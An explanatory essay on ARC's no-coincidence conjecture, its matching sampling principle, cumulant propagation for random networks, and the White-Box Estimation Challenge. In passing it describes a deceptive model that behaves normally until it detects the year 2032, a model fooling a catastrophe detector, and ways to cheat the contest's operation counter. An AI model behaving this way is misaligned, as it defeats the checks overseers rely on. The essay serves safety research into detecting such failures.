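In the conjecture, the list of positions becomes an advice string, written π (the letter has nothing to do with the number), and the checking program becomes a verifier, V. ARC conjectures that there is a single verifier V that runs in polynomial time, takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, and meets two conditions:

1. Whenever P(C) holds, some advice string makes V accept C, and the string's length is at most a polynomial in the size of C.
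2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means that the running time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. This rules out trying every input. With n = 100, a circuit has a million gates, but 2^200 (more than 10^60) of its inputs end in 100 zeros.

The wire-following program meets the second condition but fails the first, because a circuit can satisfy P in other ways. The conjecture is that one program can handle all of them. ARC expects the advice could even be short, roughly proportional to the size of the circuit. It also admits that the formal statement is weaker than the idea behind it, because some verifier might meet both conditions using advice that can't naturally be interpreted as a description of the circuit's structure.

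### Two rejected drafts

ARC's first draft used ordinary circuits that take n bits and output one bit. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input, which would be extremely unlikely if its outputs were like coin tosses.

But random circuits don't behave like random functions. An ordinary gate such as AND gives the same output for several different inputs, which loses information that no later gate can recover. In some of the most natural kinds of random circuit, such as very deep ones built in layers, most circuits give the same output on every input. If a large share of random circuits always output 1, a circuit that does so is unsurprising. The draft is then trivially false, because V would have to accept all of those circuits while rejecting 99% of random ones.

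A different way of drawing random circuits might avoid this, but then V could succeed by sampling. It could run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if every output was 1. Every circuit that always outputs 1 would pass. A circuit that behaved like a random function would pass with probability 1/128, which is less than 1%. The draft would be true, but V would not need advice, and its test would not explain why a circuit always outputs 1.

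In the second draft, the circuit took 2n bits and output n bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. V can't rule this out by sampling, because a circuit that behaves like a random function outputs all zeros on about 2^n of its 2^(2n) inputs, so V would have to try about 2^n inputs to find one. But deep random circuits still tend to give the same output on every input, and the coincidence then holds unless that output is all zeros.

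Reversible gates solve this problem because they lose no information, but the choice of gates still matters. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips its third bit when its first two are both 1. In a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, an input of all zeros always produces all zeros, so P never holds. A verifier that rejected every circuit would then meet both conditions, since the first would not require it to accept any. ARC avoids this by drawing from all 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

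The final version also needs P to be rare among random circuits, and some proven results support this. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly such circuits become "approximately k-wise independent", and proves that they do when their gates act on neighbouring wires in a fixed layout. For k = 2, this means that the outputs for any two different inputs are distributed almost exactly like two different strings chosen at random. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) covers gates placed on randomly chosen wires, which is closer to ARC's setting.

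The case k = 2 is enough to show that P is rare. The number of inputs that break P averages about 2^n, and pairwise independence limits its variance to about 2^n too. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that no input breaks P is at most the variance divided by the square of the average, which is about 2^(−n). For n = 10, that is about 1 in 1,000. This is much larger than e^(−1024), which depends on the unproved assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. But it is still below 1%, so the second condition doesn't contradict the first.

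ARC does not claim to have found every trivial solution. It says that if a clever sampling method made the final version trivial too, it would want to revise the statement. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

### Why the second condition says 99%

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Whether P(C) holds is a coNP question, because a single input that breaks P proves that the answer is no. A "yes" seems much harder to certify, since it is a claim about all 2^(2n) inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that some "yes" answers have no short certificates.

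P is as hard as any question in coNP. To see why, take an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Asking whether any input makes D output 1 is a standard NP problem called Circuit-SAT, and every other NP problem can be translated into it. D is satisfiable if such an input exists. From D, construct a reversible map on three blocks of n bits, called x, y and z:

- If D(x) = 1, leave all three blocks as they are.
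- If D(x) = 0, flip every bit of z.

The map is reversible because x never changes, so applying it twice restores the original input. Building it from three-bit gates takes some routine work, since the circuit has to store intermediate results on spare wires and then restore those wires to their starting values.

Suppose z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates P. If D(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones, which does not violate P. P therefore holds exactly when D is unsatisfiable, meaning that D(x) = 0 for every x. If every true case of P had a short certificate, so would every unsatisfiable circuit, and NP would equal coNP.

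A footnote in ARC's post gives this construction but gets the last step backwards, an error a proof assistant would have rejected. It concludes that P holds if and only if the original circuit is satisfiable, when it should say unsatisfiable. The main text is correct that deciding P is coNP-hard, but the proof needs the corrected step.

ARC points out that if the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Taken literally, the 100% version is false, because some random circuits satisfy P and V has to accept them. The comparison makes sense if the second condition covers only the random circuits that don't satisfy P. V would then have to be right about every circuit, including the ones built from D.

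If V only has to reject 99% of random circuits, it can accept any circuit that looks unusual. The circuits built from D all have a distinctive form that random circuits almost never have, so V can accept every one of them without working out whether D is satisfiable.

In an example from ARC, V probably has to accept some circuits that don't satisfy P. Take a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only the middle n bits affect whether P holds, so there are 2^n cases, each of which breaks P with probability 2^(−n), and P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that satisfy P, and there is no apparent quick way to tell them from the rest. It will therefore probably have to accept them all on the grounds that the first n bits are unchanged, even though P fails for most of them. This does little harm, since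 hardly any random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

Unlike a proof checker, which must never accept a false statement, V may accept circuits for which P is false, as long as this happens for few random circuits. ARC describes a successful advice string as a heuristic argument that P(C) is plausible, written in a formal language that V can read. It hopes that finding a good V would be a step towards making heuristic arguments precise in general.

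### What a machine could still check

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if it is true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. A proof would have to show that V accepts every circuit that satisfies P, which means ruling out that some huge circuit satisfies P by luck. The estimate of e^(−2^n) makes such a circuit extremely implausible, but it treats the circuit as random, and the behaviour of any particular circuit is fixed. ARC doesn't expect there to be a proof that gets around this.

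A refutation would also be very hard to find, because it would prove that NP and coNP are different and so settle the P versus NP problem, probably the most famous open question in computer science. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit that satisfies P would have a short certificate, and V could accept exactly those circuits. Since these make up fewer than 1% of random circuits, the conjecture would be true.

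This makes the conjecture a poor formal target as it stands. A program could check a proof or a refutation, but there may be no proof to find, and a refutation would be a major breakthrough. An automated alignment researcher could work on it for years without submitting anything.

A machine could check solutions to some narrower problems. One is to look for flaws in the conjecture's wording by searching for a trivial verifier, which would be a short program with a short proof that it works. Another is to prove conditional results, such as that the conjecture follows from some assumption or implies a stronger version of itself.

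The most useful narrower problem may be to propose a specific V. ARC considers it realistic to find one that probably meets both conditions, even if nobody could ever prove that it does. For some verifiers, the second condition can be proved. For the wire-following program, for example, somebody could bound the probability that a random circuit contains a suitable wire, and a proof checker could confirm the calculation.

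For other verifiers, people could test the second condition with a competition. A program would draw 1,000 random circuits, and an opponent would try to find advice that makes V accept them. Checking each success would require running V only once. If the opponent succeeded with many more than 10 circuits, V would have failed.

The first condition is harder to test. A challenger could build a circuit that satisfies P for a well-hidden reason and ask V's designers for advice that works. If they couldn't provide any, that would be evidence against V but not proof, because the advice might exist without anyone having found it. Small circuits are easy to check exhaustively, but checking them provides little evidence about a claim that concerns growth. With n = 10, for example, V could ignore its advice and run the circuit on all million inputs.

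### Attempts to break or strengthen it

The informal notes *refuting NCP* describe one person's attempts to find a counterexample to the no-coincidence principle (NCP). One attempt used random logical formulas. A formula with enough random clauses almost certainly has no satisfying assignment, but proofs of this in the usual systems tend to be exponentially long. This is not a counterexample, because people should expect such a formula to have no satisfying assignment, so there is no coincidence to explain.

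The notes also raise the opposite worry, that the principle may be true simply because a circuit is so unlikely to satisfy P by chance that none should. But this calculation suggests only that any large circuit satisfying P has some structure. The conjecture also requires a single fast program that can recognise every such structure from a short description. The notes conclude that the principle probably holds for "dumb reasons" in many systems that are roughly "compressible", but not in general.

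*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (de Bona, 2025) proves that, under an extra assumption, V can meet the second condition for any chosen percentage below 100, not just 99%, of the random circuits for which P fails.

The method uses V to check for its own mistakes. Suppose that V can wrongly accept up to 1% of the circuits for which P fails. The advice that made V accept C and an input that shows P fails for C are together short proof of such a mistake, so whether V makes a mistake about C is an NP question. By the hardness result, a fast algorithm can translate C into another circuit, f(C), for which P fails exactly when V makes a mistake about C. The improved verifier takes advice about both circuits and accepts only if V accepts both.

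If P(C) holds, V is not mistaken about C, so P also holds for f(C), and suitable advice exists for both. If V is mistaken about C, P fails for f(C), and V gets another chance to reject. De Bona assumes, roughly, that V then rejects in at least some fixed fraction δ of cases, and he calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. Repeating the process m times reduces the error rate to at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m. If δ were 0.1, 22 rounds would bring it below 0.1%. However, V's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

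The weak point is the assumption, because the translation might produce circuits that all share some odd feature, and V might accept every one of them. In the comments on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, one ARC researcher said he did not see why the assumption should be true. However, he found the strengthened conjecture plausible and said that an unconditional proof of this kind would not make him much less confident in the original.

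Another ARC researcher considered a stronger assumption, which de Bona had said might keep V's running time much lower. If the running time grew only in proportion to the logarithm of 1 over the error rate, V could reach an error rate smaller than a single circuit's share of the total. It would then make no mistakes, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The researcher thought an easy proof of that was unlikely, which is a reason to doubt the stronger assumption. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

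### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from the neural networks that ARC wants to explain. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when a neural network with random weights behaves enough like a random function to replace reversible circuits in the conjecture.

The answer depends on the activation function, the simple function that a network applies to each number between layers. Dunbar and Aaronson tracked how the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs changes from layer to layer. They found that in a wide network with suitably scaled weights, the correlation fades to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

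For example, the function z² − 1 has an average of zero, and each layer changes a correlation of k into k², so a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then about 0.06, then about 0.004. Without the −1, the average is 1 and each layer changes k into (1 + 2k²)/3, so a correlation of 0.5 stays at 0.5 through any number of layers. Among the functions people use in practice, tanh meets the condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets it only after subtracting the constant 1/√(2π).

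This result is weaker than the one for circuits. It relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and it makes the dependence between outputs only polynomially small, while reversible circuits make it exponentially small. Matching them might require an exponentially wide network.

Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a conjecture for tanh networks and said they were agnostic about whether it is true. The network takes n numbers, each −1 or 1, and outputs n numbers. The coincidence is that no input makes all n outputs negative. The rest of the conjecture follows ARC's version, with a fast verifier, short advice and the 99% condition.

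As printed, this statement appears to be false for a trivial reason. Each of the 2^n inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(−n), so on average one input does. If the outputs are close to independent, as the theorem was meant to ensure, there is a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, that no input does. V would then have to accept more than a third of random networks while rejecting 99% of them. ARC's version avoids this because 2^(2n) inputs could break P.

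This is easy to repair by restricting the coincidence to the first n/2 outputs. An average network would then have 2^(n/2) inputs that break it, and the probability of having none by luck would be roughly e^(−2^(n/2)). But a solver given the printed statement could have submitted a valid refutation that had nothing to do with explaining networks. A fully formal version would also have to say how to round the weights, because a computer can't read a real number with infinitely many digits.

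### What an answer would show about real networks

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained model's performance is an apparent coincidence. GPT-4 predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights would, and ARC wants to find the structure that causes this. It doesn't need people to understand the explanation, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture is false.

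If the conjecture is true and the verifier is accurate, Dunbar and Aaronson would see this as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpreting models feasible. If the conjecture is false, they would see this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect them inside AI models.

The second inference is too strong. The first condition covers every circuit that satisfies P, so a refutation could rest on a family of extremely rare and contrived circuits. It would show that some circuits have no short explanation that a fast program can recognise, but not whether training ever produces such circuits. Trained networks are also unusual among circuits because training builds them through many small improvements.

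The first inference also has a gap, because the conjecture is about whether advice exists, not how to find it. If a programmer scrambles a circuit that satisfies P for a simple reason, the original circuit, the reason, and the random seed used in the scrambling are still good advice, because V can repeat the scrambling and check that the result matches. The conjecture could therefore be true even if a developer with only the finished model had no way to explain it. ARC plans to record structure during training to avoid this problem, but the conjecture does not cover training.

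A proof or a well-tested V would therefore support ARC's general outlook but would not give ARC a usable method. ARC has since focused on its estimators, as in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

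## Turning a partly formal principle into a scored problem

ARC builds estimators because testing cannot measure very rare failures. Its researchers start from a simple plan for making a model safe. Engineers build a catastrophe detector, which labels each of the model's outputs catastrophic or harmless. The detector could be a group of trusted AI systems that investigate every output at length, so it may be too slow to run on everything the model does once people are using it. The engineers then search for kinds of input likely to set off the detector, and train the model to set it off less often.

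ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives two main reasons why this plan is incomplete. First, a model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC hopes to prevent with mechanistic anomaly detection. Second, when catastrophes are rare, running the model on random inputs takes far too long to show how likely they are. The estimators are for the second problem. A failure that is rare in testing can become common when circumstances change. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

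To show what an estimator could gain, ARC uses the example of a detector that signals a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Suppose the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so somebody running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to see one. Somebody who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability from a million samples and multiply the results, using 3 million samples in total.

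These would be rough estimates, since a million samples contain a one-in-a-million event only about once on average. With ten million samples per condition, each estimate would typically be off by about a third and the product by a little more than half. A mistake about the structure would matter far more. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

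### The matching sampling principle

A person can understand three independent conditions, but ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be too complicated for people to understand. It wants to write the structure in a formal language, as an advice string that an algorithm can use. The string might be as long as the network and just as unreadable. The matching sampling principle is ARC's claim about how well such an algorithm can do.

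The standard of comparison is ordinary sampling. To estimate a network's average output, a sampler draws 1/ε² random inputs, runs the network on each, and averages the results. The number ε sets the accuracy, so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs. The expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the network's output. ARC's first draft of the principle claims that every network architecture has an estimator, and that every setting of the network's weights has an advice string at most proportional to them in length, such that for every ε:

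1. The estimator's running time is at most proportional to the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can compress. Suppose a network's output depends only on the first ten bits of its input, and otherwise looks random. Advice can show that the other bits don't matter, but the estimator still has to try the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits. If it has time for only 512, it must guess the outputs for the rest, and its error will be only somewhat lower than a sampler's.

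For very rare events, matching sampling is a weak guarantee. In the example of the three conditions, a budget of 3 million runs allows a typical error of √(10⁻¹⁸ / 3,000,000), or about 6 × 10⁻¹³. That is roughly 600,000 times the probability being estimated, so an estimator that always answered zero would satisfy the bound. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling on any network will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

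The first draft also has a trivial solution. For any network, the advice string can state the average output, and the estimator can copy it. This meets the time and error conditions without describing the network.

ARC fixes this by giving the network two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For a language model, c might be the start of a conversation and x the rest of it. The estimator receives the weights, advice that does not depend on c, and a randomly chosen c, and has to estimate the average output over x for that context. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, and the advice is far too short to list an answer for each. The fix requires many contexts, because with a ten-bit c there would be only 1,024 answers, and the advice for a large network could still contain them all.

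ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts c, because a single context could encode an arbitrary program for the network to run. The advice has to be the same for all contexts, so it would contain nothing about that program.

### Finding the advice during training

The repaired principle, like the no-coincidence conjecture, is only a claim that good advice exists. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm takes a random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, and produces the finished weights. The claim is that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which takes the same seed and produces the advice in at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC averages the estimator's error over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining took as long as training, a developer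 would need twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

This version is also ARC's main answer to obfuscated networks, whose weights may hide what they compute. The explaining algorithm can follow every step that produced the weights, so it doesn't have to rely on the weights alone. In the ARC paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) expect that analyzing either trained networks or networks chosen by an adversary will require access to the process that selected them.

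Even with a full record, the estimator may have to rely on advice it cannot verify. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high purely by chance. The explaining algorithm can detect and record this, but it cannot write a short proof that the estimator could check. Letting the estimator check the advice would multiply its permitted running time by the length of the weights, which is a factor of about a billion for a network with a billion parameters. ARC instead accepts unverifiable advice, arguing that what matters is whether the final estimates are accurate on average.

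Training might also hide structure without anyone intending it. A network could begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to its own weights. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its idea of using compressed weights as advice might then fail, and that it may be useful to compress the function's output instead.

### Why no program can check the full principle

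ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, it means deducing a network's average output from its structure instead of generalizing from samples.

Suppose that a network outputs either 0 or 1, that a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output close to 0, and that it outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further advice would return 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because a hundred inputs are known to give 1 and nothing in the structural analysis suggests that any others do. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator may return 1 only if its advice contains that explanation.

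Random sampling meets the time and error conditions on average, so the problem is interesting only because it also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, a condition nobody can state exactly. ARC offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimator avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, but adds that this is not entirely correct. A program that enforced the rule would accept an estimator that ran the network on a fixed list of 10,000 well-spread inputs and averaged the results, although this generalizes from examples just as random sampling does. A stricter program that banned running the network would reject a legitimate estimator that tries all 1,024 settings of the ten input bits that affect the output. To tell these two estimators apart, a checker would have to determine why each one ran the network on the inputs it did.

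ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. That is enough for a small research group, but not for a proof checker or an automated alignment researcher trying to get a high score. The principle also covers every possible architecture, and no finite set of tests could cover them all.

ARC has responded by studying special cases in which the right answer is a definite number. In one, the estimator receives some randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space and must estimate the probability that another random direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with all of them. ARC's algorithm processes the directions one at a time, after each one replacing the exact function with its best approximation by a simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate. ARC also has algorithms for the probability that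 a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and for the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a matrix of random plus and minus ones. In these cases, a program can compare an estimator's error and running time with those of sampling, so people can find out whether a method works without first deciding whether it is mechanistic.

### Estimating random networks without running them

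Wu and colleagues studied the case closest to a real neural network. Their multilayer perceptrons have L hidden layers of n neurons each. Every layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs from a standard normal distribution. Given one network's weights, the task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs.

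Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate approximate cumulants for one layer after another, without running any input through the network.

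The simplest version follows each neuron's mean and a single average variance for the layer. In a very wide network it goes as follows:

1. Each neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of inputs that have mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has mean 0, and its variance is the total of the squared weights, which is about 2.
2. The algorithm treats this sum as a bell curve and calculates what ReLU does to it. The result has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68.
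3. Each neuron in the second layer receives a weighted sum of these values. Its weights don't add up to exactly zero, so it has a mean of its own. Across neurons, these means have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The variance around them is about 1.36.
4. The algorithm repeats the calculation for each neuron, using that neuron's own mean, until it reaches the output.

This version ignores correlations between neurons, so the next one tracks the covariance of every pair. The algorithm can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the covariances. At a ReLU, it multiplies the covariance of two different neurons by each neuron's probability of being positive. For two neurons with mean 0, a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. This is only the largest term in an infinite series, but covariances between different neurons are typically about 1/√n, so the later terms are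 small in a wide network.

The same shortcut would cause a large error for a neuron's variance, which is not small, so the algorithm calculates variances separately. Higher-order versions need a similar correction whenever the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. Some versions also need to keep one extra number, a sum over the cumulants of the next order up. When Wu and colleagues left out both corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. They say their theoretical analysis led them to these corrections. ARC had published cumulant propagation in 2022, but says it found these details only after it made beating random sampling its goal.

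Wu and colleagues proved two theorems for networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials. The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling, where n is the network's width. A version that stores the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n², so it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but they expect the theorems to extend to it with more work.

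The theorems guarantee nothing for any particular width, so Wu and colleagues also ran experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. They estimated the true averages with 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, and counted the arithmetic operations each method used. For the same amount of arithmetic, the compressed versions had errors around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, their most detailed version did worse than sampling. Sampling is no less accurate in a deep network, but the error of cumulant propagation seems to grow roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant it follows. With K = 3, doubling the depth makes the error about eight times larger. The comparison also depends on counting operations rather than elapsed time, because ARC's code often runs slower than sampling.

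In another experiment, closer to ARC's aim, Wu and colleagues changed the end of a network so that its average output was the probability that a number exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, a hundred times smaller.

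Wu and colleagues also trained a small network without sampling any inputs, by adjusting its weights to reduce the algorithm's estimate of its error. It learned to imitate a random network twice its width, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the small network stopped being random as it learned.

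### The contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms for the same problem. ARC was very confident that entrants could improve on its methods, and strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But it allowed any method, because it wants whatever works best. It also encouraged entrants to use AI systems, partly to see how far they could get on a research problem with a clear numerical goal.

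An entrant submits a program that takes a network's weights and returns an estimate of every neuron's average value. Only the last layer counts towards the score. The grader compares the estimates with reference values from a very large number of samples, and AIcrowd gives the score for each network as:

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used / computation allowed)

Lower scores are better. A sampler that halves its number of samples doubles its expected error and halves the other factor, so it gets about the same score. Using less than half the budget earns no further bonus, so inaccurate programs can't win by using very little of it. If a program exceeds the budget or crashes, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

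Three rounds have used different networks, according to AIcrowd, its *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* and its *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

| Round | Network | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 8 layers of 256 neurons | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 32 layers of 256 neurons | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 16 layers of 1,024 neurons | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

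In both Phase 1 and Phase 2, the budget is enough for a simple sampler to run the network about 65,000 times.

The final ranking uses networks that no entrant has seen. These serve the same purpose as the random context in the matching sampling principle, because nobody can hard-code the answers for unknown networks into a submission.

The weak point is the program that counts operations. ARC warned from the start that people could cheat it, for instance by changing the counts held in memory. In Phase 1, entrants could also do arithmetic outside the counter, and the organisers counted the time it took against them. Phase 2 bans this. Automated checks look for violations, AI systems may examine whatever the checks flag, and a person reviews any unresolved case. Lean's kernel can check a proof without anyone inspecting how it was produced.

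### What won, and whether it helps

Phase 1 did not go as ARC had expected. The organisers reported that its best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, constructed algebraically to spread evenly in all directions. The public score was 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than the 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. The method uses no randomness that depends on the network and does not analyse the network's mechanism. It is a real example of the well-spread fixed list that ARC's rule of thumb would let through.

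In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published methods with help from an AI system. The figures come from entrants' own write-ups and the public leaderboard, and AIcrowd had not announced final results when it opened Phase 2. Much of the improvement came from reducing the compute needed for arithmetic, for example by multiplying matrices faster and skipping neurons that almost never fire. The two best public scores were far lower than any published method could explain, and the organisers removed both after a final rescoring.

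The survey also describes a more direct comparison of the two approaches by an entrant called Team Puffi. Its best-scoring entry ran each network on 66,048 well-spread inputs, then corrected the result with a cumulant-based estimate of the network's ninth layer, which reduced the final error by about 18%. A separate entry used a purely mechanistic method that improved on ARC's own, with 77% less error than the third-order version of cumulant propagation, but it still scored about 18 times worse than the entry based on fixed inputs, and worse than ordinary sampling.

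An entry like skye_nygaard's could win the contest and still be nearly useless for alignment. The contest rewards accurate estimates of the average output, and a well-spread set of 66,048 inputs measures averages well. But a failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not occur on any of them. The method also depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and the messages people send to a chatbot don't. ARC could use the result mainly as a stronger baseline, to show how much a mechanistic estimator must improve to be worth having.

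This kind of method seems to be near its limit. According to the survey, the entrant kaileh57 proved that for an idealized, infinitely wide network of the Phase 1 depth, no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs with nonnegative weights could do more than about 0.02% better than the algebraic set. Further progress would have to come from cheaper arithmetic or from methods that adapt to the individual network, and the latter is closer to what ARC wants.

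The organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep for Phase 2 so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. If the error of cumulant propagation does grow as (L/n)ᴷ, the change reduces the third-order version's error by a factor of about 8³ = 512, while a sampler with 65,000 runs gains nothing. The change is reasonable because Wu and colleagues' theorems are about wide networks, but it means that a win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence for ARC's general conjecture.

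Early Phase 2 entries mix the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes one that takes three quarters of its answer from a method based on covariance propagation and one quarter from sampling. On 100 public networks, it used 9% of the allowed computation, and its score was about 25% lower than its baseline's. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

ARC also gives separate prizes, of $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the method that most improves its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque AI-optimized code. ARC's staff award these prizes at their discretion. The score makes judging easy, but people still have to decide whether an entry is mechanistic, because nobody could write a rule for that.

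The separate prizes also encourage people to publish. The earlier forum version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. An automated researcher could create the same problem by submitting a high-scoring program that nobody understands. ARC has said it is unsure whether it could learn anything general from such a program.

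A score based on rare events would suit ARC's purpose better than one based on averages, but the grader would still need to know the right answer. Wu and colleagues' 17 billion samples would contain a one-in-a-billion event about 17 times, which is enough for a rough reference value, but they would almost certainly not contain an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling can therefore score an estimator only on events that appear often enough in the samples to measure. Checking its accuracy on much rarer events would require a proof or a network whose answer is already known.

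### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice each time training changes the weights, so that the estimates remain good.

Cumulant propagation can't do this alone. It works on random networks because low-order cumulants capture most of what matters, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important. For example, a network might learn to respond only when a certain twenty neurons are active together, which an algorithm that tracks only pairs and triples would miss. ARC suspects that the advice could identify which high-order cumulants to track.

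ARC's first serious attempt at this was for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution. The advice is a set of tables that describe the network as a polynomial in its inputs, and ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these tables. ARC can do this by brute force when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method for more moderate widths.

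This would also make a good scored problem. Entrants could receive the weights and the full training record, and the grader could test their estimates on new training runs. The results would be better evidence about ARC's programme than another round on random networks.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and left doubting that its plan could work. ARC recommends his series of posts for understanding the objections. He wrote them before the 2026 results, when ARC's main evidence came from small language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation in language models* compares ARC's methods on those models with importance sampling, which tries inputs more likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for that choice. Matolcsi points out that the method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling. Wu and colleagues'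 algorithm has since outperformed several baselines at estimating rare-event probabilities, but only in random networks.

In his post *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi argues that multiplying probabilities would give wrong answers on real data. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each of these properties appears in 2 prompts out of 10,000. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹², but if they always occur together it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so nobody can find it by studying the model.

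According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimator only needs to know as much about such correlations as the model does. He finds this reasonable, but thinks it means abandoning the prediction of ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually doesn't know how often strange prompts will trigger it. He also never understood what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense. If it means a number that a scheming model uses in its plans, extracting that number is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

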